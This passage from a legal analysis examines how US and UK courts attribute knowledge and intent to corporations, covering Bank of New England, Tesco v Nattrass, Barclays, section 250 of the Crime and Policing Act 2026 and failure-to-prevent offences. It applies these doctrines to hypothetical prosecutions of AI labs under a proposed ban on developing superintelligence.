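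The jury also had little need to combine different employees' knowledge to find that the bank knew the reporting rule. In May 1983 the bank had told its branch managers and head tellers in a memo that they must report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. An auditor had discussed the obligation with both Murphy and Orlandella.

But Wong described only one occasion, and the bank was guilty of 31 offences. For the other offences, Bownes relied heavily on the bank's indifference. Employees thought McDonough's behaviour was odd, speculated that he was a bookie, and suspected that he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid reports, but they did not ask whether they should report the withdrawals. In August 1984, law-enforcement officers told the bank that the withdrawals were reportable. It still had time to report the last one but did nothing for nine months.

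The employees' combined knowledge was not enough to convict the bank. The prosecution also had to prove willfulness, either through an employee or through the bank's own conduct. Bownes accepted disregard for a regulatory statute and indifference to its requirements as willfulness, though the word might require more elsewhere. To convict a lab of acting with the purpose of creating superintelligence, a jury would have to find purpose, which the jury in *Bank of New England* did not have to find.

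### The D.C. Circuit's resistance

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has been the most persistent critic of aggregation. It first objected in *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996), in a majority opinion by Judge Silberman. Air France had shipped 575 carpets from Austria to Virginia. Its staff packed them badly, in breach of the airline's manual, and its cargo agent, Dynair, left them outdoors for five days, where rain damaged 86 of them. A treaty capped the airline's liability at about $9 a pound unless it had committed willful misconduct. The trial judge found that the series of mistakes, taken together, amounted to willful misconduct.

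Silberman reversed the decision. He required proof of willful misconduct to show that somebody was actually aware of the danger, though a court could infer this from the circumstances. The owner had not shown that the packers in Austria knew the carpets would probably stand outside in bad weather. He also had not shown that Dynair's workers expected rain or knew that the packaging would fail in it. In a footnote, Silberman wrote that employees' individual acts of negligence cannot, without something more, "be combined to create a wrongful corporate intent".

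The D.C. Circuit's footnote reads *Bank of New England* somewhat narrowly, as a case in which knowledge came from several people but willfulness came from specific employees. That accurately describes one half of the trial judge's instruction but leaves out the other half, flagrant organizational indifference, which Bownes had expressly approved and which did not require a willful employee.

The issue returned in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.*, a civil racketeering case in which the government accused cigarette makers of decades of fraud, which requires a specific intent to deceive. The companies complained that the trial judge had merely compared their public statements with what they collectively knew, without finding that any individual meant to deceive. The D.C. Circuit (2009) said that, like other courts, it was "dubious of the legal soundness" of collective intent, and it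 even listed *Bank of New England* among the decisions supporting its doubts. But it did not have to rule on the theory, because the trial judge had also made adequate findings about individual executives.

The companies still lost on this point. The D.C. Circuit said that when company research shows that smoking is addictive, internal memos acknowledge it, and an executive then publicly denies it, a court may infer that the executive intended to deceive, even without proof that the memos reached that executive. Widespread knowledge in a company is good evidence of what its senior people knew, and the court thought it proved at least that they had recklessly disregarded the truth. A prosecutor could make the same argument about an AI lab. If forecasts of superintelligence had circulated throughout the lab, a jury might not believe a head of research who denied having heard of them. Because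 the conclusion is about one person, the argument doesn't require a theory of a collective mind.

Judge Tatel's opinion in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010) went further and rejected the summing of knowledge itself, at least under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. SAIC was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive material. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest but was also working for firms involved in that kind of recycling. A jury found that it had knowingly submitted 60 false claims, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million. Only $78 of this was for breach of contract, so nearly all of the judgment depended on what SAIC knew.

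The trial judge had told the jurors to combine what the employees knew into "one collective pool of information" and ask whether it gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims. Tatel objected that the jury could then have found SAIC liable even if nobody there knew about both the promise and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. He described the theory, in a phrase borrowed from the Fourth Circuit, as "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". He vacated the False Claims Act judgment and ordered a new trial, although he thought the evidence about individual employees was enough for another jury to reach the same verdict.

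Tatel distinguished *Bank of New England* on two grounds. First, like Silberman, he said that willfulness in that case had depended on specific employees, whereas the jury instruction in SAIC's case let pooled knowledge prove the guilty state of mind on its own. Second, and more important to him, the False Claims Act already dealt with compartmentalisation, because Congress had defined "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, the government could try to prove either of these. If the government could prove neither, Tatel saw no reason to hold the contractor liable for what amounted to negligence.

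That second ground would apply to only some bans on superintelligence. If a statute covered recklessness, a lab could argue that Congress had already decided how to deal with organisations that keep themselves ignorant, so courts should not add a further doctrine. If the statute required knowledge and did not mention deliberate ignorance, Bownes's worry about compartmentalised companies would be more pressing.

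### One employee's knowledge and another's act

A company may also have one employee who has all the relevant knowledge and another who performs the act. The Fourth Circuit faced this in *Harrison* (2003), the case from which Tatel took his phrase about scraps. Despite its misgivings about aggregation, the court refused to require that a single employee know about both the wrongdoing and the false certificate that concealed it. It reasoned that such a requirement would lead companies to set up separate offices that did nothing but sign government certificates in ignorance.

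The question came up again in *United States v. Walmart Inc.* (D. Del. 2024), the federal government's civil suit over Walmart's opioid prescriptions. One of the government's claims was that members of Walmart's compliance team knew certain prescriptions were invalid, while the pharmacists who filled them did not. Walmart argued that the same agent must both commit the act and have the knowledge. The government relied on *Harrison*. According to Law360's *Judge Refuses To Fully Dismiss Complaint Against Walmart Alleging CSA Violations* (2024), the judge allowed this claim to continue, relying on a case that neither side had cited, and dismissed two other claims.

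The Washington Legal Foundation, in *United States v. Walmart Inc.* (2022), objected that the government wanted billions of dollars without proving that any employee whose conduct was at issue knew of wrongdoing. The objection would be stronger if the knowledge had been scattered among employees, but the government alleged that the compliance team had all of it, partly because pharmacists had sent the team thousands of forms explaining why they had refused to fill prescriptions. One compliance director wrote that driving sales was a better use of managers' time than analysing the forms. Walmart settled for $50 million in August 2026 with no determination of liability, according to the DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026).

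CVS has made Walmart's argument in a similar suit in Rhode Island. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in the Boston Globe, CVS argues that it is "the pharmacists who must have knowledge", not staff at headquarters. This is difficult to argue in Rhode Island because the state is in the First Circuit, where *Bank of New England* is binding precedent.

Investors who sue for securities fraud have had less success with aggregation. In a case against Exxon over its accounting for oil and gas assets, a federal judge in Texas told the jury that a company has the required state of mind only when "a single corporate official" has it, and that jurors could not assemble it from the collective knowledge of officers and employees. Goodwin's *Jury Returns Complete Defense Verdict for Exxon and Its Officers* (2026) calls the instruction particularly important to Exxon's victory, but the jury rejected all of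 the plaintiff's theories and might have done so without the instruction.

The appeals courts are less divided than these results suggest, because they have mostly been answering different questions. The First Circuit has approved adding up knowledge in a criminal case, and Bownes could cite older Eighth and Tenth Circuit decisions about trucking companies. The D.C. Circuit has rejected it under one civil statute, and has cited decisions from the Fifth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits to support its doubts about collective intent. The Tenth Circuit is on both lists, which is consistent if a company can have collective knowledge without having collective intent. A federal prosecutor in a case about superintelligence could therefore ask for a collective-knowledge instruction, with a much better chance in the First Circuit than in the D.C. Circuit, but asking for a collective-intent instruction would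 be risky in any circuit.

### Is it fair to add knowledge together?

The best argument for aggregation is that a company chooses how to divide its work and profits from the division. If the law counted only what one person knew, the company would gain a legal advantage by keeping its departments apart. AI labs already have a legitimate reason to do so, since they want to protect their secrets from competitors and spies. A lab that restricted each team to its own part of a project could build very capable models while its employees knew very little about the project as a whole. In her *Saba* dissent, Judge Wald was more concerned about "creeping unaccountability" than about the creeping tort liability that the majority had warned of. She worried that customers would bear the loss when many employees were each a little careless in "compartmentalized functions".

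The argument against aggregation is that it treats almost any large organisation as knowing almost everything. Somebody in a lab of several thousand people has probably come across each paper, test result and rumour that would look ominous in hindsight. Prosecutors can pick out the relevant pieces because they know what happened later. Perhaps nobody had a reason to connect them at the time, and a company cannot circulate every fact to every employee. Aggregation could then make a company guilty of knowing something that even a well-run company would have missed.

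Courts can also apply a narrower rule, wilful blindness, under which a defendant who deliberately avoids learning a fact may be treated as knowing it. The law firm Troutman (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Third Circuit held that wilful blindness can support a strong inference of the guilty state of mind in a case about false or misleading statements. The rule covers a lab that separates its teams so that nobody will find out, but not one whose teams drifted apart through growth and bad management. It's debatable whether the second lab deserves a criminal conviction.

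The two instructions in *Bank of New England* are a reasonable compromise when read together. The jury could add up what the employees knew, but it also had to find a further fault, in a person or in how the bank was run. Most of the unfairness that Tatel identified arises when a court also treats the combined knowledge as proof of that fault.

### Three teams and no aim

Suppose a lab has three teams that rarely talk to each other, and a manager approves a training run because she wants a better coding assistant. The infrastructure team knows that the run will use ten times as much computing power as the last one. The forecasting team, which has not heard about this plan, puts the chance of producing a system that the law defines as superintelligence at 1 per cent for a run like the last one, 10 per cent with ten times the computing power, and 40 per cent with thirty times. A third team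 has found that the current model can rewrite its own training software so that each operation achieves three times as much. Ten times the computing power, used three times as efficiently, is equivalent to thirty times. Taken together, what the employees know implies a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence, but no employee believes that the chance is 40 per cent.

By Bownes's reasoning, a court could treat the lab as knowing all three facts. It would also have to treat the lab as having done the multiplication, and Dalton's remark about "full import" would support that. If the offence required only recklessness, the prosecutor would then have a fairly strong case, because a 40 per cent risk of superintelligence is surely substantial and a better coding assistant would hardly justify it.

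The Model Penal Code defines recklessness as *consciously* disregarding a risk. The lab would argue that nobody can consciously disregard a risk that nobody has thought of, and *Saba* would support this argument by analogy. The prosecutor's case would be stronger with evidence of indifference, for example that the lab had no procedure for showing forecasts to the people who approved training runs, or that it ignored forecasters who asked for one. A test like the one in the draft UK bill, based on what a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have done, would make the lack of awareness less important, but an English court would first have to decide whether to add the employees' knowledge together.

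Suppose the combined forecast was 99 per cent. A court that accepted aggregation might conclude that the lab knew superintelligence would result, because it was practically certain. Superintelligence would still not have been the lab's purpose. Several facts together can imply something that none of them implies alone, but aims don't combine in this way. The infrastructure team wants to finish the run on schedule, the forecasters want accurate estimates, and the third team wants faster software. Combining these aims does not produce an aim of building superintelligence, and neither does raising the probability that it will result.

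If one team is building wings and another an engine, it seems natural to say that together they intend to build an aeroplane, because we assume that they share a plan for one or that someone with such a plan is directing them. If a lab's director had a plan for superintelligence and directed the three teams accordingly, the prosecutor could rely on the director's purpose and would not need to combine the teams' aims. If the plan existed only in the lab's budgets and targets, the prosecutor would be relying on organisational intent, which is a separate theory.

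The earlier example, in which the chief executive wants superintelligence but the head of research approves the run to improve a product, is harder. The chief executive has the entire forbidden purpose, so the court need not piece it together from several employees, but it would have to decide whether it may combine one person's purpose with another person's act. The Supreme Court considered a similar question about an employer in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), where one agent had a discriminatory motive and another made the decision. As the District of Delaware noted, the justices called the answer "not so clear" and left it undecided. *Harrison* and the *Walmart* ruling would help a prosecutor somewhat, but both were civil cases about knowledge, and a criminal court would have good reason to be more cautious about purpose.

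## The UK identification doctrine and the senior manager rule

British courts have generally refused to apply respondeat superior to crimes that require a guilty mind. They developed the identification doctrine instead, under which a company has a guilty mind only if someone who counts as its "directing mind and will" has one. Very few people qualify, and in one case a bank's chief executive did not. Since 29 June 2026, a statute has also made an organisation guilty of any offence a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority. ControlAI's draft bill has no attribution rule, so a court would apply this general law.

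### A tanker with bad boilers

In 1911 the steamer *Edward Dawson* left the Black Sea carrying 2,011 tons of benzine. Its boilers leaked salt water into their furnaces, and in a gale off the Dutch coast it could not raise enough steam to keep away from the shore. The ship ran aground, the benzine caught fire, and the cargo's owners sued the company that owned the ship.

Employers ordinarily had to pay for their employees' negligence. But the Merchant Shipping Act 1894 excused a shipowner from paying for a fire that happened "without his actual fault or privity", meaning without the owner's personal blame or knowledge. In *Lennard's Carrying Company v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whose fault counted as the company's own. Viscount Haldane reasoned that a corporation has no mind of its own, so the court must look for a person who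 is its "directing mind and will". The obvious candidate was John Lennard, a director who managed the ship through a second company. He either knew the ship's boilers were defective or had no excuse for not knowing.

The decision rested partly on the burden of proof. The company had to show that it was not at fault, but Lennard did not testify and nobody produced the company's constitution. Haldane therefore presumed that Lennard's fault was the company's. He wanted to stop shipowners from escaping liability merely by being companies, but in the best-known later cases his phrase "directing mind and will" helped companies avoid liability.

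### The missing washing powder

In September 1969, a window poster at a Tesco supermarket in Northwich offered Radiant washing powder for 2s. 11d., a shilling below the usual price. After the special packs ran out, an assistant refilled the shelf with ordinary packs without telling the store manager, Mr Clement. Clement failed to check the shelf but wrote "All special offers O.K." in his records. A pensioner who was charged full price complained, and magistrates fined Tesco £25 for a misleading price.

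The offence required no guilty mind, but Tesco had a defence if another person was to blame and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco had trained and supervised its managers carefully, so the question was whether Clement's carelessness was also Tesco's. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords decided it was not and quashed the conviction. Lord Reid explained that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers "speak and act as the company". Someone lower down does so only if the board has delegated some of its management functions to that person, with full discretion to act independently of its instructions. Clement managed about 60 staff, but he took orders from a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director, who were all below the board.

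The prosecution's lawyers asked the Lords to imagine three supermarkets of the same size in neighbouring towns. An individual owns and runs the first, a small company's managing director runs the second, and Tesco owns the third. If all three managers made Clement's mistake, only Tesco would escape conviction, and there would be "one law for the rich and another for the poor". Reid answered that Clement was the equivalent of the small shopkeeper, and that the authorities could have prosecuted him personally. This answer is reasonable for the first shop but weaker for the second, where both the manager and his company would be guilty.

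In May 1971, an MP complained in Parliament that nobody had expected a large concern to be able to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister planned to do nothing about it. According to Horder's *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2025), Parliament first significantly changed the common-law principles in 2023.

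### Attribution according to a statute's purpose

Judges had meanwhile developed a more flexible approach, though mainly outside the criminal courts. In 1990 two investment managers at Meridian, a Hong Kong company, joined a scheme to take control of a cash-rich New Zealand company and use its assets for themselves. They secretly bought shares in Meridian's name. New Zealand law required investors to give notice once they knew they held a stake above a certain size. The two managers deliberately gave none, and the board did not know that Meridian owned the shares.

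In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, rejected Meridian's argument that it could not report a share purchase it did not know about. Lord Hoffmann thought it was a mistake to look for the company's real mind, because there is "no such thing as the company as such", only rules under which certain people's acts count as the company's. If the usual rules would defeat the purpose of a statute, a judge should work out whose knowledge the legislature meant to count. Here, that meant the people with authority to buy the shares. A board that leaves share dealing to its managers will often not know what the company owns, so a disclosure law that depended on the board's knowledge would achieve little.

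According to a 2018 Lincoln's Inn lecture, Hoffmann ended the canonical status of Haldane's phrase. He read Haldane as interpreting one section of a shipping statute, not as giving a general account of whose mind counts as a company's.

This approach would suit a ban on superintelligence. A judge could reason that Parliament would not have wanted a lab to escape liability because its board left training to the scientists, and so count the purpose of whoever controls the large training runs. But English criminal courts have been reluctant to use *Meridian* in this way. In the *St Regis Paper* case, a paper company that had entrusted its waste disposal to a manager named Steer was charged with intentionally making false entries in environmental records. The trial judge relied on *Meridian* to treat Steer's state of mind as the company's, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2011. It held that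 *Tesco* still applied unless a statute's wording and purpose justified a broader rule, which they did not in this case. Steer had charge of one function, much as a head of research does, so *St Regis* is a bad precedent for anyone prosecuting a lab at common law.

### The chief executive who was not the bank

In 2008 Barclays urgently needed new capital to avoid a government bailout, and Qatari investors were willing to provide some of it. The bank stated in its published documents that it would pay them a commission of 1.5 per cent, the same as similar investors. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, alleged that the Qataris had insisted on 3.25 per cent. By its account, senior executives paid the difference through a sham agreement for £42 million of advisory services, and used a second agreement, for £280 million, to do the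 same in a second fundraising. The SFO charged the bank, its chief executive and other senior staff with conspiracy to commit fraud.

A judge dismissed the charges against Barclays, and the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) asked the High Court for permission to bring them again. In *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018), Lord Justice Davis refused permission even on the assumption that all the SFO's allegations were true.

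The board had approved a commission of 1.5 per cent and delegated the final decision to a committee on which non-executive directors had to be in the majority at every meeting. The executives had considerable freedom to negotiate with the Qataris, but only the board or the committee could complete the transaction, or, for the second fundraising, perhaps the chairman and chief executive jointly. Davis would treat someone as the bank's directing mind for a deal only if that person had "entire autonomy to do the deal in question". The chief executive sat on both the board and the committee, but Davis refused to attribute to either body what the chief executive had kept from it.

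The SFO complained that this put the paperwork ahead of what really happened. Davis replied that the resolutions were not "mere pieces of paper", because they determined how much power the executives had. He also thought it would be extraordinary if Barclays were guilty of conspiracy even had the committee become suspicious and stopped the deal, as the SFO's argument implied. But people commit conspiracy as soon as they agree to carry out the crime, and a company might deserve some blame for its chief executive's conspiracy even if its other directors prevented the harm. Davis had a stronger argument on a separate charge over a $3 billion loan to Qatar. The SFO alleged that the loan was meant to pay for Barclays shares, but the bank's credit committee had approved it on the express condition that nobody used it for that.

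The executives denied any dishonesty, and the SFO secured no convictions against them. A jury had acquitted the last three by 28 February 2020, according to Fountain Court Chambers.

Suppose a lab's board reserves the right to approve any training run costing more than £100 million. The chief executive wants superintelligence but tells the directors that the next run is for a coding product, and they approve it. By Davis's reasoning, the chief executive's purpose would not count as the lab's, because the chief executive could not authorise the run alone.

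### Why large companies were harder to convict

*Tesco* and *Barclays* make it hard to attribute intent to a large company. Under *Tesco*, its middle managers are too junior to be its directing mind because they take orders from above. Under *Barclays*, its top executives are not its directing mind for decisions that need approval from a board or committee, which may include the most important ones. That leaves the board and its committees, whose members may know less about the offence than anyone else involved. In a start-up with a single director who designs the training runs, the director's purpose is the company's. Intent is therefore easier to attribute to the start-up than to a large lab, although the lab has far more computing power and is much more likely to succeed in building superintelligence.

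Davis acknowledged the criticism that large companies escape liability more easily. He answered that the board of a large company has to delegate, and that judges should not presume it does so to avoid responsibility. This is a fair point about motives, but large companies still escape more easily when their motives are innocent. Such a rule even penalises informality, since a lab with proper approval procedures is harder to convict than one where the founder simply decides.

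By 2022 the government had asked the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, for alternatives. Paul Hastings' *Expansion of corporate criminal liability* (2023) traces the later legislation to the options paper the Commission published in June 2022. In a 2023 impact assessment, the Home Office called the corporate liability laws for economic crime "not fit for purpose".

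### The senior manager rule

Parliament first changed the rule for economic crime only. Section 196 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* took effect on 26 December 2023. It made an organisation guilty if a senior manager, acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, committed one of a list of offences such as theft, false accounting and conspiracy to defraud. It also covered attempting, encouraging or assisting a listed offence. A new offence of developing superintelligence would have been outside the rule unless Parliament added it to the list.

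Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* repealed section 196 and extended its senior manager rule to every offence under the law of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) calls this a wholesale change to the common law and notes that the change went through Parliament quietly and without amendment.

A "senior manager" is an individual who plays a "significant role" either in making decisions about how to manage or organise the whole or a "substantial part" of the organisation's activities, or in actually managing or organising those activities. A strategist with no staff could qualify by helping to make the decisions, and an operations chief who carries out other people's strategy could qualify by managing the activities.

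A person's job title does not determine whether they are a senior manager. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) emphasises their actual influence on decisions, and CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds that someone may gain or lose senior manager status as their role changes. Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers* suggests that regional managers below board level may qualify. Tesco's regional director might therefore be a senior manager today, although Clement, who ran one of several hundred stores, probably would not be.

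The manager must also have acted within the "actual or apparent scope of their authority". Apparent authority is roughly the authority outsiders would expect someone in that position to have. Travers Smith report that, according to the government's explanatory notes, nobody needs to have authorised the crime. It's enough that the manager could do that type of act, or that a person in that position ordinarily would. Barclays would probably have been guilty under this rule if the facts the SFO alleged were true. Negotiating with investors was part of the executives' jobs, and it would no longer matter that a committee had the final say. The SFO would still have had to prove that one of the executives committed the fraud, which it failed to do when it prosecuted them individually.

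Unlike the American federal rule, section 250 does not require the manager to have intended to benefit the company. Osborne Clarke conclude that a company can be liable even when it is the victim. Travers Smith say it is untested whether the section covers a manager who steals from or defrauds the company. The wording supports Osborne Clarke's view, though a court might decide that a manager who steals from the company is not acting under its authority. For an AI lab, the difficult case would be a chief scientist who secretly used its chips to pursue superintelligence for a competitor. A British court might convict the lab, whereas an American court would probably acquit it.

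Section 250 has a narrow territorial limit: an organisation avoids liability only if all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and the organisation would not have committed the offence by doing the same things itself. If an American lab's research chief planned a training run in San Francisco and started it on chips in Texas, the lab would not be liable under section 250 unless the British offence applied to conduct abroad. If the research chief did part of the work at the London office, the exemption would not apply, though the prosecutor would still have to prove an offence under UK law.

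A company cannot defend itself by showing that it tried to prevent the offence. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, stresses that a company is exposed however good its compliance framework is. A company also cannot always avoid conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement. Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) warns that these agreements will not be available for many of the offences that section 250 newly covers. In this respect the rule is at least as strict as respondeat superior. A lab that had told its head of research in writing never to pursue superintelligence would be guilty if the head of research did so anyway while approving training runs.

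Courts had barely begun to interpret these words when section 250 came into force. Baker McKenzie reported in June 2026 that nobody had yet brought a prosecution under section 196, so there was no case law on the definition that section 250 took over. Official guidance was also thin. Ropes & Gray's *UK authorities revamp joint corporate prosecution guidance* (2025) describes how the Crown Prosecution Service and the SFO revised their joint guidance on prosecuting companies in August 2025 to take account of the 2023 Act, but Parliament had not yet extended the rule to all offences. On 29 June 2026, the Home Office's *Circular 004/2026* (2026) notified official bodies of certain provisions of the new Act that took effect that day and told them to read the circular alongside the Act and its explanatory notes.

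### Four jobs at an AI lab

In a hypothetical lab with 3,000 employees whose board must approve the most expensive training runs, the chief executive is plainly a senior manager. At common law, the chief executive would normally be the lab's directing mind for decisions the board had left to them, but not for the runs that need board approval. Section 250 therefore makes the biggest difference for those runs, which are the most likely to produce superintelligence and the ones for which a ban would matter most.

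The chief scientist decides which research the lab pursues but reports to the chief executive. Under *Tesco* and *St Regis*, they would probably not be the directing mind, unless the board had given them full control of research and made them answerable to nobody for how they ran it. Under section 250, they would very likely be a senior manager, because research is a substantial part of what an AI lab does and they help decide how to organise it. The title alone would not be enough. Some chief scientists only write papers and give advice, and for them a prosecutor would have to show that the lab arranged its work according to that advice.

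The head of pretraining is a harder case. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous quantity of text. This manager would almost certainly not be the lab's directing mind, since they have superiors, as Clement did. Whether they manage a "substantial part" of the lab's activities depends on how a court measures it. They might supervise 100 of the lab's 3,000 staff but use half of its computing budget. In a prosecution over superintelligence, computing power seems the better measure, because it accounts for most of the spending and most of the danger. But a defence lawyer would point out that section 250 uses one definition for every offence, so the meaning of "substantial" shouldn't depend on the crime charged.

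Large companies could keep some of their old advantage here. Pretraining is a much smaller part of the business at a conglomerate that also sells advertising, phones and cloud storage than at a company that only builds AI. A manager in charge of pretraining might therefore be a senior manager at the AI company but not at the conglomerate. If the conglomerate's AI work is in a separate subsidiary, a prosecutor could avoid this problem by charging the subsidiary, though the parent would have more money to pay a fine.

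A team lead with ten researchers would probably not satisfy either test, though in the United States the team lead's purpose could be enough to convict the lab. In a company with only 25 employees, however, the same team lead might be managing a substantial part of the business. Section 250 therefore still exposes small companies to liability for the acts of people who would be too junior to matter at a large one. But a large company can no longer protect itself just by requiring its executives to get approval.

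### One manager has to commit the whole offence

Section 250 applies when "a senior manager" commits an offence. It widens the group of people whose offences make the company liable, but it doesn't combine what different people did or thought. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 defines senior management as a group, and a jury applying it considers how that group managed or organised the company's activities. Section 250 uses almost the same words to describe an individual.

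In the earlier example, only the chief executive wanted superintelligence, while the head of research approved the run and an engineer started it. Although the chief executive and the head of research are both senior managers, a prosecutor can't combine the intent of one with the act of the other to make one offender. The prosecutor could try to show that the chief executive ordered or encouraged the run, since English law generally treats someone who deliberately encourages a crime as guilty of it. But if the head of research and the engineer had no forbidden purpose, they may have committed no crime for the chief executive to encourage. The prosecutor would then have to argue that the chief executive committed the offence through them, or that the chief executive's own work, such as raising money for superintelligence, was an activity "designed to" develop it. ControlAI's wording is broad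 enough to make the second argument plausible.

The common law also offers little help when knowledge is split among several people. Davis accepted that a board may delegate its powers to a committee, whose collective acts can then count as the company's. But he described a committee acting together with the necessary knowledge, not one whose members each knew a different part of the facts.

Recklessness under ControlAI's draft would be easier to prove, but the court would still focus on one manager at a time. In the example of the three teams, the employees' combined knowledge implied a 40 per cent risk, but nobody knew this. If the prosecutor relied on section 250, what mattered would be what the manager who approved the run knew. If she had never seen the forecasts, she could argue that a reasonable person with only her knowledge would have approved it too. The prosecutor would have to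 persuade the jury that a reasonable person about to use ten times as much computing power as before would have asked the forecasters first.

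## Failure-to-prevent offences: liability without corporate intent

Section 250 makes an organisation guilty only if one of its senior managers commits a crime. To cover crimes by junior staff and outside agents, Parliament has made it an offence for an organisation to fail to prevent bribery, fraud or the facilitation of tax evasion. A company is guilty if somebody working for it commits the underlying crime, unless it proves that it had good enough procedures for preventing it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the company intended anything.

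### Three regimes with one structure

Section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010* is the oldest and simplest failure-to-prevent offence. Suppose an engineering firm hires an agent to win a contract abroad, and the agent bribes an official. The bribery is the base offence, meaning the crime that triggers the firm's liability. The agent is "associated" with the firm because he performs services on its behalf, as an employee or subsidiary might. Section 7 also requires a link between his crime and the firm, which exists here because he paid the bribe to win the firm business. The firm is therefore guilty, even if its directors knew nothing about the bribe, unless it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent bribery.

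The prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the agent committed bribery, even if he was never prosecuted for it. According to the official notes to the *Bribery Act 2010*, the firm has to prove its defence only on the balance of probabilities, by showing that its procedures were more likely than not adequate.

The Criminal Finances Act 2017 created two tax offences, one for UK taxes and one for foreign taxes. Both require that a taxpayer criminally evaded tax and that somebody associated with the company deliberately helped. An accountancy firm is not guilty merely because a client evaded tax, or because a careless accountant failed to notice. Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 added an offence of failing to prevent fraud, which came into force on 1 September 2025 and applies only to large organisations.

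| | Bribery | Tax evasion | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Businesses of any size | Companies and partnerships of any size | Those with at least two of: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, more than 250 employees |
| Base offence | Offering, promising or giving a bribe | Deliberately helping somebody evade tax | A fraud offence on a statutory list |
| Link to the organisation | The associate intends to win business or a business advantage for it | The associate is acting in that capacity, with no need for an intent to benefit it | The associate intends to benefit it, or a client they serve on its behalf |
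| What the organisation must prove | Adequate procedures | Reasonable procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none | Reasonable procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none |

The change from "adequate" to "reasonable" procedures may help defendants a little. A prosecutor could argue that procedures which failed to stop a bribe were obviously inadequate, although that would make the defence useless, since a company needs it only after a failure. It would be harder to argue that the failure shows the procedures were unreasonable, because reasonable procedures can fail.

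The size threshold in the failure-to-prevent-fraud offence would work badly for AI. A start-up with 40 researchers, £1 billion from investors and no customers would meet only the test for assets, so the offence would not cover it. It would cover a chain of garden centres with 300 staff and a turnover of £40 million.

Each statute requires the government to publish guidance on prevention. According to the Fraud Advisory Panel's *Criminal Finances Act 2017* (2020), the six principles in the tax guidance mirror those for bribery. A company should assess its risks, adopt procedures that are proportionate to them and backed by top management, and carry out due diligence, for instance by checking the agents it hires. EMM Legal's *Failure to prevent fraud* ends a similar list with staff training and regular monitoring.

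### Skansen and the large settlements

In *R v Skansen Interiors Ltd* (2018), a jury had to decide whether a company's procedures were adequate. Skansen was a London refurbishment firm with about 30 employees. Its managing director had paid £10,000 in bribes to win contracts worth £6 million. Prosecutors charged the company although a new chief executive had discovered the bribery, stopped a further payment of £29,000, dismissed the people responsible and reported it to the police.

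Skansen argued that a small firm in an open-plan office did not need elaborate rules. Its policies told staff to act honestly, its contracts had clauses against bribery, and more than one person had to approve an invoice. The jury convicted it. By then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which meant no punishment. Juries don't give reasons, but Skansen had no specific anti-bribery policy and little evidence that it had trained anyone. An AI lab that relied on a general statement of its values would be taking a similar risk.

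Large companies have mostly negotiated instead. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay about £497 million plus costs to settle charges that included conspiracy to corrupt, false accounting and failure to prevent bribery. Airbus agreed in 2020 to pay about €991 million in the United Kingdom, as part of a €3.6 billion settlement with British, French and American authorities. All five British counts were for failure to prevent bribery. Both companies obtained deferred prosecution agreements, which in Britain need a judge's approval.

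The most recent agreement was with Ultra Electronics, a defence supplier that used agents to seek three public contracts in Oman and Algeria. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*, a judge approved it on 1 May 2026, and the company agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs. The offence depends on what the agent was trying to obtain, so it did not matter that Ultra never won the two Algerian contracts. Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026) notes that this was the SFO's first such agreement in five years and its first successful corporate bribery case since Glencore's £276 million penalty in 2022.

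These settlements are weaker evidence about the base offence than the sums suggest. The Serious Fraud Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Ultra states that nobody made any findings against any individual. According to Mondaq's *What is to come from the SFO in 2026*, in twelve years of these agreements the SFO had convicted only one individual after a company's admissions in a connected agreement. A company can settle without a jury deciding whether its agent was guilty. If a lab contested a charge, the prosecutor would have to prove the agent's guilt, and the settlements don't show how often prosecutors could do so.

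The energy services company Petrofac instead pleaded guilty in 2021 to seven counts of failing to prevent bribery. About five years later, two of its former executives are on trial in London, accused of paying $23 million in bribes to win contracts worth $3.4 billion in the United Arab Emirates, as Prickett (2026) reports in *Former Petrofac executives in court for bribing UAE officials*.

### Trials still to come

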